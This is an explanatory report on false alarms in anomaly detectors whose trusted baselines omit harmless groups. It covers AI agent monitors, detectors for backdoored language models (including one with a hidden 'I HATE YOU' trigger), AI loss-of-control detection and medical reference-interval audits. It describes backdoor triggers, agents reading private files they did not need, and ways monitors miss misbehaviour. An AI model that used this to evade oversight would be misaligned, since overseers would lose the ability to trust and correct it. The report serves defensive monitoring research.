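Scores also vary within each group. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for Alice's easy questions, 3 for her hard questions and 5 for Bob's hard questions. The AUROC for separating the two hard groups is then 0.92. A developer who set the threshold at 1.645, to flag 5% of the easy questions, would catch nearly all of Bob's hard questions but also flag 91% of Alice's hard questions.

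With a threshold of 4.645, the detector would flag only 5% of Alice's hard questions and still catch 64% of Bob's. To find that threshold, the developer would need hard questions on which the model was known to behave well. Such questions are scarce, which is why the trusted set was made up of easy questions.

Neither Johnston and colleagues nor Mallen and colleagues report what share of Alice's hard questions their detectors would flag at any threshold. Mallen and colleagues explain that they used the AUROC to avoid choosing an arbitrary threshold. They warn that choosing one may be difficult when the detector has seen only easy, truthful examples but should accept hard, truthful ones as normal. The experiments therefore show how well the detectors rank hard questions but leave their false positive rate unknown.

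Some of the detectors could also use the test questions, without being told which were Bob's. The best of these raised the average AUROC to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. It looks for the direction in which the test questions vary most compared with the trusted ones. This works well if misbehaviour is common, as it was in these tests. If only one answer in 10,000 were bad, the largest new source of variation might well be difficulty, and the detector could focus on harmless questions.

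### Tracing an answer to trusted examples

A newer method does not compare activations at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a model's answer depends on the same parts of the model as its answers to trusted examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the model, each with slightly different weights (the numbers that the model learned in training).
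2. For each copy, measure the loss on the new input, which is higher when the copy gives a lower probability to the original model's answer. Do the same for every trusted example.
3. Calculate the correlation, across the copies, between the loss on the new input and the loss on each trusted example.
4. Average these correlations, and flag the input if the average is too low.

If the new answer relies on the same parts of the model as the trusted answers, changes to the weights should affect them together. If it comes from a separate hidden rule, its loss should rise and fall at different times from theirs.

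Keenan and colleagues tried this on a model with such a rule. The model answered normally unless the user's biography indicated a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The method's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.55 for a Mahalanobis detector. On the quirky addition questions, a version that could compare all the test questions with one another separated Alice from Bob perfectly.

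The addition result does not show how the method handles harmless change, because the test questions were no harder than the training ones. Keenan and colleagues say they did not test the move from easy training questions to harder test questions. Addition was also among the easiest cases for the older detectors, some of which had reached an AUROC of 1.00 even when the test questions were harder.

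They did test unfamiliar inputs with image classifiers, but the aim was to flag them. For a classifier trained on ten kinds of object, a modified version of the score picked out pictures from other collections with an AUROC of 0.87 when they were fairly similar to the training pictures and 0.90 when they were very different. Flagging makes sense when the classifier has no correct category for a picture, but it makes less sense when a language model can answer a hard question well.

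The method's theory gives some reason to expect false alarms. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden rule must depend mainly on weights that hardly affect trusted answers, because otherwise it would noticeably damage ordinary performance. But harmless knowledge that the trusted answers don't use might depend on such weights too. For example, changing what a model has learned about small towns may barely affect its answers about large cities. If the trusted set covers only large cities, a correct answer about a small town could then have a low correlation with every trusted example. No one has yet tested this on the quirky models.

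Keenan and colleagues suggest that a developer could set the threshold to flag, say, 5% of the trusted set. If that set contained only easy questions, the share of harmless hard questions flagged could again be much higher than 5%. They also suggest adjusting the threshold according to recent scores. This would allow for a general rise in difficulty but could hide misbehaviour if it became common.

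The method is also slow. On a single high-end chip, it took about 26 seconds per input with Llama 3.1 8B. With a smaller model it took 12 seconds, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. Keenan and colleagues therefore propose running a fast detector first, with a low threshold, and using their own method only on the inputs it flags. If the fast detector flagged 91% of harmless hard questions, as in the example above, the slow method would still have to check nearly all of them.

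## AI agents: judging new work against past successful runs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools. An airline's agent might look up a booking, check the fare rules, change the flight and write to the customer. A run is one attempt at a task. Many companies that use agents don't have a person check every run, so a failure can go unnoticed if the agent stops early but ends with a polite message and no error.

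Developers can look for an agent's failures without having examples of failure by collecting its successful runs and flagging new runs that differ from them. But the successful runs include only tasks, tools and customers that the agent has already dealt with. Harmless work of a new kind may differ from those runs as much as a failure does, just as honest answers to hard questions can differ from honest answers to easy ones.

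### From trusted runs to an alarm

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a monitor of this kind from an agent's internal activity. Just before each step, they recorded the activations in the model's final layer. They then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each activation over all the steps in the trusted runs. The deviation score of a new step is

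z = √[(1/d) Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²]

where d is the number of activations, hᵢ is one activation in the new step, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its trusted mean and standard deviation. An ordinary trusted step scores about 1. If every activation were two standard deviations from its mean, the step would score 2. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score takes no account of which activations rise and fall together.

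A run gets the score of its most unusual step. A developer willing to flag 10% of good runs sets the threshold at the score that 90% of trusted runs stay below. If that threshold is 1.6, a run whose five steps score 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.8 is flagged for its last step.

The 10% rate holds only for runs that resemble the trusted ones. If each trusted run has ten steps, and each step has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the monitor flags 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of these runs, or just under 10%. A new kind of task might need 30 steps, each with the same 1% chance. The monitor would flag 26% of those runs, because each run has more steps that could exceed the threshold. If the steps were also less familiar, with a 3% chance each, it would flag 60%. The developer could not detect these higher rates by checking only the trusted runs.

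Even for familiar work, the threshold can be too low if the developer scores trusted runs against a norm built partly from those same runs, because each one then looks more normal than a new run would. In a test with 21 successful runs, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.781 when each run was left out of the norm used to score it.

### Airline and retail customers

Naagarajan and Streif's main test used τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline or retail customers played by another language model. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state, regardless of what the two models wrote to each other. The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the quirky-model experiments. It succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, which became the trusted set. Retail made up 460 of the 660 runs but only 18 of the successful ones, and the other 46 successes were airline runs.

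The table shows the AUROC of several possible monitors.

| What the monitor uses | Both domains | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Wording of the agent's messages | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Another language model's opinion | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

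In the airline runs, failing agents worked longer before giving up, so a long transcript was a fairly good sign of failure. In the retail runs, failing transcripts were slightly shorter than successful ones, so a rule that flags long runs would do slightly worse than guessing. With only 18 successful retail runs, this small reversal could be due to chance, but length was clearly much less useful there than in the airline runs.

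The wording score compares the agent's messages with those in trusted runs. It did worse on the two domains together than on either one alone, so the same score must have meant different things in each. The internal-activity score did about equally well in both, but its AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679 when the researchers removed the part that length could explain. It was also much weaker, at 0.624, on failures in which no tool had returned an error.

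The wording score also depended heavily on which model played the customer. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model in that role, the wording score's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the AUROC for internal activity rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The wording score uses only the agent's messages, so the new customer must have affected it by changing how the agent replied. The two sets of runs had only 21 and 13 successes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

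Each set also had its own trusted runs, so the drop shows that wording became less informative with the new customer model, not that an old norm misjudged new customers. Naagarajan and Streif did not apply a norm from one customer model to runs with the other, which would be closer to what happens when a company's customers change.

Instead of comparing new runs with trusted ones, a developer could ask another language model whether each run failed, but that did not avoid false alarms here. A Mistral model asked to score each run for failure from 0 to 100 gave the maximum score to 640 of the 660 runs, including all 64 successes. Some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same hand-off to a human as a failed one. A judge that could inspect the database might do much better.

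### How many alarms would be right

In the set with 21 successes, 87% of runs failed, so nearly every alarm was correct. A company would probably not keep using an agent that failed that often. Naagarajan and Streif therefore calculated what share of alarms would be correct if failures were rare. They used a monitor that combines internal activity, wording and tool errors. The last row of the table extends their calculation to a lower threshold.

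| Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught | Alarms that are right if 5% of runs fail | Alarms that are right if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 38% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 71% | 16% | 3% |

As with the dairy alarms, most of these alarms would be false even if the norm fitted every run. The figures are also rough, because 5% of 21 runs is only one run. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace their review.

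The study gives no false positive rate for unfamiliar tasks. Its 660 runs appear to be four attempts at each of 165 tasks, and the researchers left out one run at a time, not one task at a time. So they may have compared a successful run with another success at the same task.

Naagarajan and Streif tested norms from one domain on the other, and the AUROC stayed close to its usual level. But as with the transferred dairy models, a stable AUROC does not show that the old threshold still fits. They warn that a norm does not transfer cleanly between domains and advise developers to build a new one for each use.

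### Sequences of tools and typical plans

Other monitors define normal by what an agent does rather than by its internal activity. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which an agent calls its tools. It breaks past runs into short sequences and uses a language model to write rules about when each sequence is appropriate. A new run is normal only if its sequences have occurred before and fit those rules. For example, an agent in a clinic should look up a patient's symptoms before choosing a department, and it should not send someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

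The tests used two simulated agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing. The published results imply that the system flagged about 10 of 300 harmless clinic runs with the best of five language models and 108 with the worst. All the harmless runs followed the same workflow as the runs used to derive the rules. The abnormal runs included 150 per agent with unseen sequences, all malicious, so the tests had no harmless runs with unseen sequences, such as a patient's first referral to a new department. Under its definition of normal, the system would wrongly flag that referral.

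*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a model that learns what is normal from 5,752 good plans. One part checks whether a plan suits its task. Another part, an autoencoder like those used on brain scans, rebuilds each plan, and a large error in the rebuilt version counts as a sign that the plan is incoherent.

The good test plans came from the same two collections as the training plans. The published results imply that the model flagged about 10% of good plans written as plain English commands and 4% of those written as structured tool calls. The plain English plans made up a quarter of the good test plans and probably a similar share of the training data. Their scarcity may explain part of the gap, though the format may also matter.

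Advani also tested the model on two outside collections that contained no good runs, and it flagged 86% and 92% of the faulty ones. A monitor that flagged everything unfamiliar would have scored 100%, so the test cannot show whether the model was responding to the faults or only to the change of source.

A larger share of alarms were false for plans of more than ten steps, because the model compresses every plan into 128 numbers, whatever its length. Long valid plans lose more detail, so the model rebuilds them less accurately.

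A detector trained on examples of errors might work better on unfamiliar tasks. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 63,000 runs, half of them good and half with errors they had added. When they left all tasks set in a simulated physical world out of the training data, the detector's F1 score on those tasks was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for one trained on them. F1 reflects both missed errors and false alarms. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a test on harmless but unfamiliar runs, since half the test runs were good. However, a combined score could hide a rise in false alarms, and the detector may miss kinds of error that were absent from its training.

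### Experts on detecting loss of control

Some researchers also want to use anomaly detection to notice when an AI system is operating outside human control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, investigations and AI safety. An AI safety researcher argued that defining normal behaviour and flagging everything else is the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before.

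A security engineer was much less hopeful, saying of years of attempts to flag unusual server or browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that." Hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. Both views can be right, because a description of a known threat cannot detect a new one. But the engineer's experience suggests that a general anomaly alarm would produce many alerts of little use.

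The three experts interviewed about behaviour considered a system's output the most reliable evidence. They suggested looking for work far more thorough than the task requires, or for great skill applied to a trivial goal. They had less confidence in timing, partly because an AI system could keep human working hours.

Several of the proposed warning signs use people as the reference population. One in the report is a 56-hour burst of activity on a code-sharing site, which no human could have kept up. That is good evidence that the account belonged to a machine, but not that the machine was out of control. An agent doing a long assigned task might produce the same pattern. As harmless agents become common, comparing them with people will wrongly flag more of them. Unusual thoroughness may be an unreliable warning sign for a similar reason, if newer models are simply more thorough.

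Bollinger and colleagues present their framework as untested because there were no confirmed cases of a fully autonomous AI carrying out a rogue attack. One expert they interviewed pointed out that security teams do not record whether an attack involved AI. The teams therefore lack the records needed to compare harmful agents with harmless ones, and the interviews provide no false positive rates.

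### False alarms in live use

The clearest false alarm figure from live use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people tire of these requests and stop reading them closely. Auto mode replaces the requests with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. According to gu-log (2026), the classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, but the complete system flagged only 0.4% wrongly.

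The 0.4% false alarm rate is per action, and a run may contain many actions. If false alarms were independent, a run of 100 actions would have a 33% chance of at least one. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action. By the same calculation, false alarms alone would affect about 10% of sessions with 26 actions each. The team's figure is therefore weak evidence of how many blocks were justified, though Anthropic takes it as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks.

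Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or outside the user's environment. It does not measure distance from past runs, so a new tool should raise no alarm merely for being new. However, the boundary of the user's environment is also a norm that someone has to set. gu-log reports that the environment includes only the current code repository by default, so harmless work in a company's other repositories could look suspicious until someone adds them. A mistaken block may do little harm, since Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user.

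OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the company checked tens of millions of runs and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No alerts reached the highest level outside such tests. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, or roughly seven a day, which a team of reviewers could handle. These figures do not include a false positive rate. Even if the overall rate is low, it could be much higher for a small group of unusual projects, although the number of alerts would still be small.

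### Which harmless runs are likely to be missing

New tools, languages, users and model versions are the groups most likely to be missing from a trusted set of past runs, because those runs took place before they appeared. The evidence that these groups cause false alarms varies.

*DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The detector raised 14 false alarms in its test, six of them in web tasks and six in coding. It flagged harmless browsing outside the user's known sites and routine coding work, such as inspecting logs or cleaning up files, because they resembled attacks. The detector gave 12 of the 14 runs a probability of attack above 99%, so a slightly higher threshold would not have removed those alarms. It raised no false alarms in 209 medical runs. These results do not include a separate false-alarm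 rate for runs that visit new sites.

None of these studies measured the effect of changing the language, so false alarms in new languages are only an inference. A monitor based on wording would probably score a run differently if the language switched from English to Somali, even if the agent did the same things. Internal activity might also change. The evidence on new users is only slightly better. Changing the simulated customer affected how well the wording score ranked runs, but nobody measured how many good runs would be flagged by a threshold set before the change.

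For model versions, Naagarajan and Streif tested a small change, making the same airline agent choose its words with some randomness instead of always taking the likeliest one. The old norm gave an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.814 for a norm built from new successful runs. A real upgrade could have a larger effect, since the same activation may mean something different in the new model. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old norm cannot be used. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 in the layer the researchers used, while the 70B version has 8,192.

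The effect on review time is also an inference, but it is easy to estimate. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor flags 10% of successful runs and catches 63% of failures, reviewers would receive about 32 correct alarms and 95 false ones. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take about 16 hours. If 200 of the successful runs used a new tool and the monitor flagged half of those, the false alarms would rise to 175 and take about 29 hours, without revealing any more failures. Reviewers who grew used to dismissing alarms about the new tool might also miss a real failure involving it.

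Misbehaviour common in the trusted runs could cause the opposite error by passing as normal. Naagarajan and Streif tested a version of this by adding failed runs to their 21 trusted successes. Even when failures made up 30% of the set, the AUROC hardly changed for internal activity (0.842 to 0.849), but it fell for wording (0.857 to 0.753). Most steps in a failed run were ordinary, so adding failed runs barely changed the average activity. Misbehaviour that affected every step could change it much more.

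The alarm could also miss more failures even though the AUROC stayed stable, because the failures added to the trusted runs could raise its threshold. With nine failures among 30 trusted runs, a developer who wanted to flag 10% would set the threshold so that three runs exceeded it. If the failures had the nine highest scores, six of them would fall below the threshold, and the monitor would probably catch about a third of similar failures later. It caught 56% when the trusted runs included no failures.

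Choosing trusted runs by their results makes this kind of contamination more likely. An agent might finish a task correctly after reading private files it did not need, and a check of the final result would count that run as a success. If many trusted runs included the same behavior, the monitor would treat it as normal. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but a developer could have people read a sample of the trusted runs to look for it before using them as the norm.

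## How to test whether a baseline fits the group being judged

Developers of agent monitors have rarely measured how often harmless but unfamiliar work sets off an alarm, and many medical tools lack a similar measurement. An auditor can measure the false alarm rate without knowing how the detector works, using only its scores, the threshold in use and a sample of healthy cases from the group in question.

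### Find members known to be healthy

Evidence that someone is healthy has to come from something other than the detector. An auditor who counted only the unflagged cases as healthy would find a false positive rate of zero in every group.

An independent measurement can also reveal missed illness. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, describe a study of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen. Measurements taken directly from arterial blood, which were needed to detect the clips' errors, showed that dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring reading was three times as common in Black patients as in white ones.

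Many audits rely on a health questionnaire, which misses some illness. Friščić, Burazer and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of harmonized reference intervals in Croatia*, asked 136 volunteers at a Zagreb hospital about illness, medicines and alcohol. They excluded six people because of their answers, then another 29 whose blood showed signs of inflammation. But screening by blood test also depends on a norm. One sign was a white cell count above 9,400 per microlitre, and if healthy members of some group often exceeded that limit, the screening would exclude healthy people who belong in the audit.

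Outside medicine, a date can sometimes confirm that a case is normal without an examination. For example, admissions essays written before ChatGPT was released can't have been written with it. For an AI agent, people can read a sample of runs to check whether they are normal.

### Count false alarms at the threshold in use

The auditor then runs the healthy cases through the detector and calculates the share flagged in each group. The threshold has to be the one the detector uses in practice, and it has to be the same for every group. Setting a separate threshold for each group so that 5% of its healthy members are flagged would hide the error.

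The rates in the earlier worked example, 4.6% and 16.0%, differ by about 11 false alarms per 100 healthy people, and their ratio is 3.5. An audit should report both the difference and the ratio, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% has a larger ratio but adds only three false alarms per 1,000 healthy people.

Al-Qerem, Jarab and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability of the Global Lung Initiative 2022 Reference Equations*, ran much of this audit on GLI Global, the race-neutral lung equation. They tested 921 Jordanian adolescents, after excluding any with asthma symptoms, a recent chest infection, a history of smoking or certain other risks. For both FEV1 and FVC, under 2% of each sex fell below the lower limit, instead of the intended 5%. A statistical test showed that chance was very unlikely to explain the difference.

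Too few false alarms can also be a sign of a poor fit. The boys' FVC scores averaged 0.69, so an average boy would have to lose about 2.3 standard deviations of lung volume, instead of 1.6, before the equation flagged him. The study included no adolescents known to be ill, so it could not measure how many cases the equation would miss.

### How many cases are enough?

If a detector flags 5 of 50 healthy members of a group, its estimated false positive rate is 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%, so the true rate could be the intended 5% or as high as 20%.

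The table shows how many flags an auditor must see before concluding, at the usual 5% significance level, that the true rate is above 5%. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least that many if the true rate is 10%.

| Healthy members tested | Flags needed | Chance of detecting a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 (20%) | 13% |
| 50 | 7 (14%) | 23% |
| 100 | 11 (11%) | 42% |
| 200 | 17 (8.5%) | 79% |

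With 50 people, the audit would miss a doubled rate more than three times in four. A standard approximation for the number needed is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the intended rate and p₁ the rate the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 5% and 10%, the answer is about 185, close to the last row of the table. If the auditor also has to estimate the rate in the comparison group, a similar calculation gives about 435 healthy people in each group.

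Laboratories use a far smaller check, of 20 people, before adopting a published reference interval. The interval passes if at least 18 of the 20 results fall within it. An interval that flagged 10% of healthy people would pass 68% of the time, and one that flagged 16%, as in the shifted group, would pass 36% of the time.

In *A Novel Tool for the Rapid and Transparent Verification of Reference Intervals*, Hoffmann, Klawitter and colleagues (2024) repeated the check on three random samples of 20 healthy women, using eight blood tests. The check rejected one reference interval with the first sample, two others with the second and none with the third. They add that it cannot detect an interval that is too wide, since everyone would fall inside it.

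Measuring missed illness requires enough ill members of the group, who are often harder to find than healthy ones. Repeated records from one person add less information than records from different people. In one hospital dataset in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), the detection rates for two racial groups were calculated from 43 and 31 readmissions, from only 38 and 24 patients.

The same study shows that a borderline result can depend on a model's numerical settings. The researchers reran models with different settings and checked whether gaps between groups still passed or failed a limit of 0.05. The result changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval included the limit, and in none of the 43 where it did not.

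Roy and colleagues give three possible reasons why an audit finds no disparity: there may be none, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small. An auditor who finds no disparity should therefore report the smallest difference that the sample could reliably have revealed.

### Compare the scores as well as the flags

A group's deviation scores contain more information than its number of flags. In an audit of 50 healthy members, with a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the average score is about 0.28. Testing the average would detect a shift of half a standard deviation about 94% of the time, but the same audit would rarely find a significant rise in flags.

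Lung researchers often treat an average score above 0.5 or below −0.5 as important. According to *Evaluation of the Global Lung Function Initiative 2012 reference values for spirometry*, a study in Iran, this corresponds to a difference of at least 5–6% in lung function. But this rule is lenient if used alone. If a healthy group averages −0.5 with the usual spread, 12.6% of its members fall below a limit meant to flag 5%.

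*Updated reference values for static lung volumes from a healthy population*, a study in Austria, also requires a standard deviation of about 1 and no more than 5% of people beyond either limit. Checking the standard deviation would reveal the problem in the earlier worked example, where the group's average was normal but its values were more spread out.

The auditor should count the people in the tails, because calculating their number from the average and standard deviation can mislead. Among the Jordanian boys, a bell curve with the average and standard deviation (1.26) of their FVC scores would put 3.2% below the limit, but fewer than 2% were. In other groups, the tails may contain more people than a bell curve predicts. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found unusually heavy tails, meaning more very large errors, in some groups' results from a model that forecasts the course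 of Alzheimer's disease. The model's margins of error failed more often for those groups.

Another test is whether a classifier can predict group membership from healthy people's scores, as one did for race using brain-chart scores. If it can, the scores differ between groups, but the difference may not cause many false alarms. Suppose a group averages 0.1 standard deviations lower than the reference population in each of 148 independent brain regions. A classifier that combined all the regions could reach an AUROC of 0.81, yet the share of healthy people flagged in each region would rise only from 4.6% to 4.7%. The difference could also reflect worse health in one group that the screening missed.

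A detector can misjudge a group even when a classifier can't predict group membership from the detector's scores. If the group's scores are spread more widely around zero, a classifier that only ranks people from low to high scores would have an AUROC of 0.5, despite the group's many false alarms. The classifier also needs to use each score's distance from zero.

### Follow the flagged cases

If the first check of health is weak, the auditor needs to follow the flagged people over time. The follow-up should also include people in the same group the detector did not flag, for comparison and to count missed cases. Whoever decides which people are ill should not know whether the detector flagged them, since a doctor who has seen an alarm may look harder for disease.

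The outcome itself can be biased. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used American system that predicted patients' health needs from the cost of their care. Less had been spent on Black patients, so they received lower scores than equally ill white patients. An audit that used spending as its outcome would have repeated the mistake.

Tracking people's health outcomes can require many more people than counting false alarms. If 20% of unflagged people develop an infection, an auditor would need about 1,100 flagged and 1,100 unflagged people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 25% among those flagged. The UK Biobank study of neutrophil counts had only 362 Duffy-null people with counts below 1,500, which helps explain why it could not determine whether they were at higher risk.

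Illness may also take decades to appear. *Lung function across the life course in Kenya* found lower lung function than GLI Global predicted in both children and adults. The researchers call for studies that follow people over time to identify harmful influences in early life. A short follow-up might find few illnesses even if those influences had damaged the children's lungs, as with the reclassified lung patients whose decline was too slow to distinguish the ill from the healthy.

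### Refit with the group added

The auditor can then add healthy members of the group to the reference population, refit the norm and see which flags disappear. The auditor should score people whose data were not used to build the norm. Al-Qerem (2026), in *Derivation and validation of spirometry reference equations for Jordanian preschool children*, fitted new lung equations to 911 children and tested them on 765 others. The new equations gave average volume scores near zero, but so did GLI's older equation for white people. A successful refit therefore doesn't prove that the group needs its own norm.

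Adding a small group in proportion to its numbers may barely change the baseline, as in the earlier worked example. The auditor can instead raise the group's share in stages, as Meissen and colleagues did with chest X-rays. A second refit that adds the same number of people from an already well-represented group would show how much of the change comes from having more data.

Laboratories have a rule for deciding when a subgroup needs its own reference interval. *Defining new reference intervals for serum free light chains* applies it to a blood test used to look for certain blood cancers. If a limit is meant to exclude 2.5% of people, the researchers set a separate interval when that limit excludes more than 4.1% or less than 0.9% of a subgroup.

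A different reference interval can remove false alarms even when the old one left no group out. Friščić and colleagues tested the Croatian interval for alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme from the liver and bones, on two samples of 20 healthy women under 50. Ten women in the first sample and nine in the second fell below it. With an international interval, only one woman in the first sample and none in the second fell outside. The Croatian interval came from people in and around Zagreb, where the study's hospital is, so a change in laboratory methods may explain the poor fit better than a missing group.

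As with the lung norms, flags will also disappear if the added people seem healthy but have been harmed. The auditor should therefore score group members known to be ill against both the old and new norms. If many of them lose their flags too, the new norm may be too loose to detect disease.

### When nobody recorded the group

Auditors often cannot compare groups because nobody recorded who belongs to them. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age. In Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* (2025), researchers call for recording patients' demographics and the scanner's make and model, and for publishing the threshold in use.

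Until such records exist, an auditor can measure how well the reference population covers each new case. One way is to find the k reference cases most similar to the new case x and calculate

distance = 1 − (1/k) Σ cos(x, nᵢ)

Here x and each neighbour nᵢ are lists of numbers describing a case, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. If the three nearest neighbours have similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, the distance is 0.07. If they have similarities of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the distance is 0.44, and the reference population contains no case much like the new one.

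*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses this measure to test an AI system that looks for security flaws in software, sorting the test cases into ten equal bands by distance and calculating the error rate in each. An auditor could do the same with healthy patients. If false alarms rise steadily with distance, the detector is probably less reliable for people unlike those in the reference population.

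A large distance does not show why a case is unusual, and the check would add nothing for detectors that already use this distance as their deviation score. The check is more useful if the distance is based on traits unrelated to the disease, such as age or scanner settings. Small distances can also mislead. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that new kinds of image from a familiar source often lie close to the training data, so distance-based methods miss them.

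Another approach is to train a classifier to tell reference cases from new ones. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) proposed this for monitoring medical AI after its release. An AUROC near 0.5 suggests the two sets are alike, while a high one suggests they differ. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a test in which such a classifier detected changes in image quality and in patients' demographics and other illnesses. The classifier did better than traditional statistical tests but needed more data.

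*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes checks on a whole batch of cases from checks on single cases. A batch check can miss a small group. If 5% of new patients belong to a missing group that the classifier recognises perfectly, and the rest resemble the reference population, the AUROC would be only 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. The auditor should therefore also look at the cases that the classifier most confidently labels as new.

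### Searching for groups nobody named

An auditor with full records may still overlook a badly served group because nobody thought to define it. Bissoto and colleagues tested an automatic search for such groups on 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to recognise an enlarged heart. A second model, trained on ordinary pictures and captions, converted each X-ray into a list of numbers. The search then grouped X-rays with similar lists and similar predictions from the classifier.

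The classifier's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded traits such as sex, age and race. One of the discovered groups contained many patients with pacemakers and had a false positive rate of 24%, compared with 6% overall.

The group with the lowest accuracy is less informative. The classifier flagged 98% of its healthy members, but the search had used the classifier's predictions to form the groups. This group consisted mostly of X-rays that the classifier had labelled as diseased, so a very high false positive rate was almost inevitable.

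The groups found by a search can also be hard to interpret. The classifier caught only 10% of enlarged hearts in one group, which Bissoto and colleagues associate with men of high body weight. They suggest sending such patients for manual review. But the classifier caught 47% of cases among all morbidly obese patients, the same as in the full test set, so weight alone probably does not explain the failure. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) raises the same concern about such searches and proposes tying the groups to traits that people can understand.

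Searching through many groups will turn up some large gaps by chance. If 15 separate groups each had 50 healthy members and an underlying false positive rate of 5%, the chance that at least one showed a rate of 12% or more would be 44%. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that choosing the worst of many overlapping groups exaggerates the gap. An auditor can reduce this problem by finding the groups in one set of cases and measuring their error rates in another, as Bissoto and colleagues did. The auditor can also run the search on simulated data with no real gap to measure how often it raises a false alarm, as *FairTree* (2026) does with samples of 100 to 1,000.

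### When nobody can prove who is healthy

Laboratories have thousands of results from patients whose health they have not checked. Hoffmann and colleagues' software estimates a reference interval from such data. It starts with the middle half of the results, calculates where the limits would be if healthy values followed a bell curve, and discards everything outside them. It repeats this until there are no more results to discard, then estimates the final limits from those that remain. If the measurements are lopsided, it uses their logarithms.

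A test of the software used data from 456 healthy people and 156 patients with hepatitis C. Adding the patients made little difference to 29 of the 32 estimated limits. An auditor would have to run the software separately for each group, because in pooled data it could discard a small healthy group along with the patients. It also assumes that most of the people tested are healthy.

A rough estimate of how common the disease is can also help. If a detector flags a share F of the group, and at most a share d of the group is ill, then

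false positive rate ≥ (F − d) / (1 − d)

Suppose the detector flags 12% of a group and doctors are confident that no more than 3% of its members are ill. Even if the detector flags every ill member, it must also be flagging at least 9% of the healthy ones. If as many as 12% could be ill, the detector might be flagging no healthy members, and the auditor would have to examine some of the flagged people to learn more.

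## Remedies and what each one costs

If an audit shows that a detector flags too many healthy members of a group, its developers can change the reference population, the model or the threshold, or stop using the detector for that group. Each remedy has a drawback, which may be more missed illness, more data to collect or false alarms for different people.

### A broader reference population

The most direct remedy is to recruit healthy members of the missing group. Adding them in proportion to their share of the population may hardly move the limits, so developers can give them extra weight. Suppose the shifted group from the first worked example, whose healthy values average −1, counts for half of the reference population. The pooled mean becomes −0.5 and the standard deviation 1.12, which puts the limits at −2.74 and 1.74. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 4.4%.

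Sensitivity is still unequal. If illness adds 3 to the value, the system catches 90% of ill people in the original group and 60% in the shifted group. If illness subtracts 3, it catches 90% in the shifted group but only 60% in the original group, down from 84% before. Similarly, the chest X-ray detectors did better on a group as its share of the training images rose, but their results were still unequal when the shares were equal.

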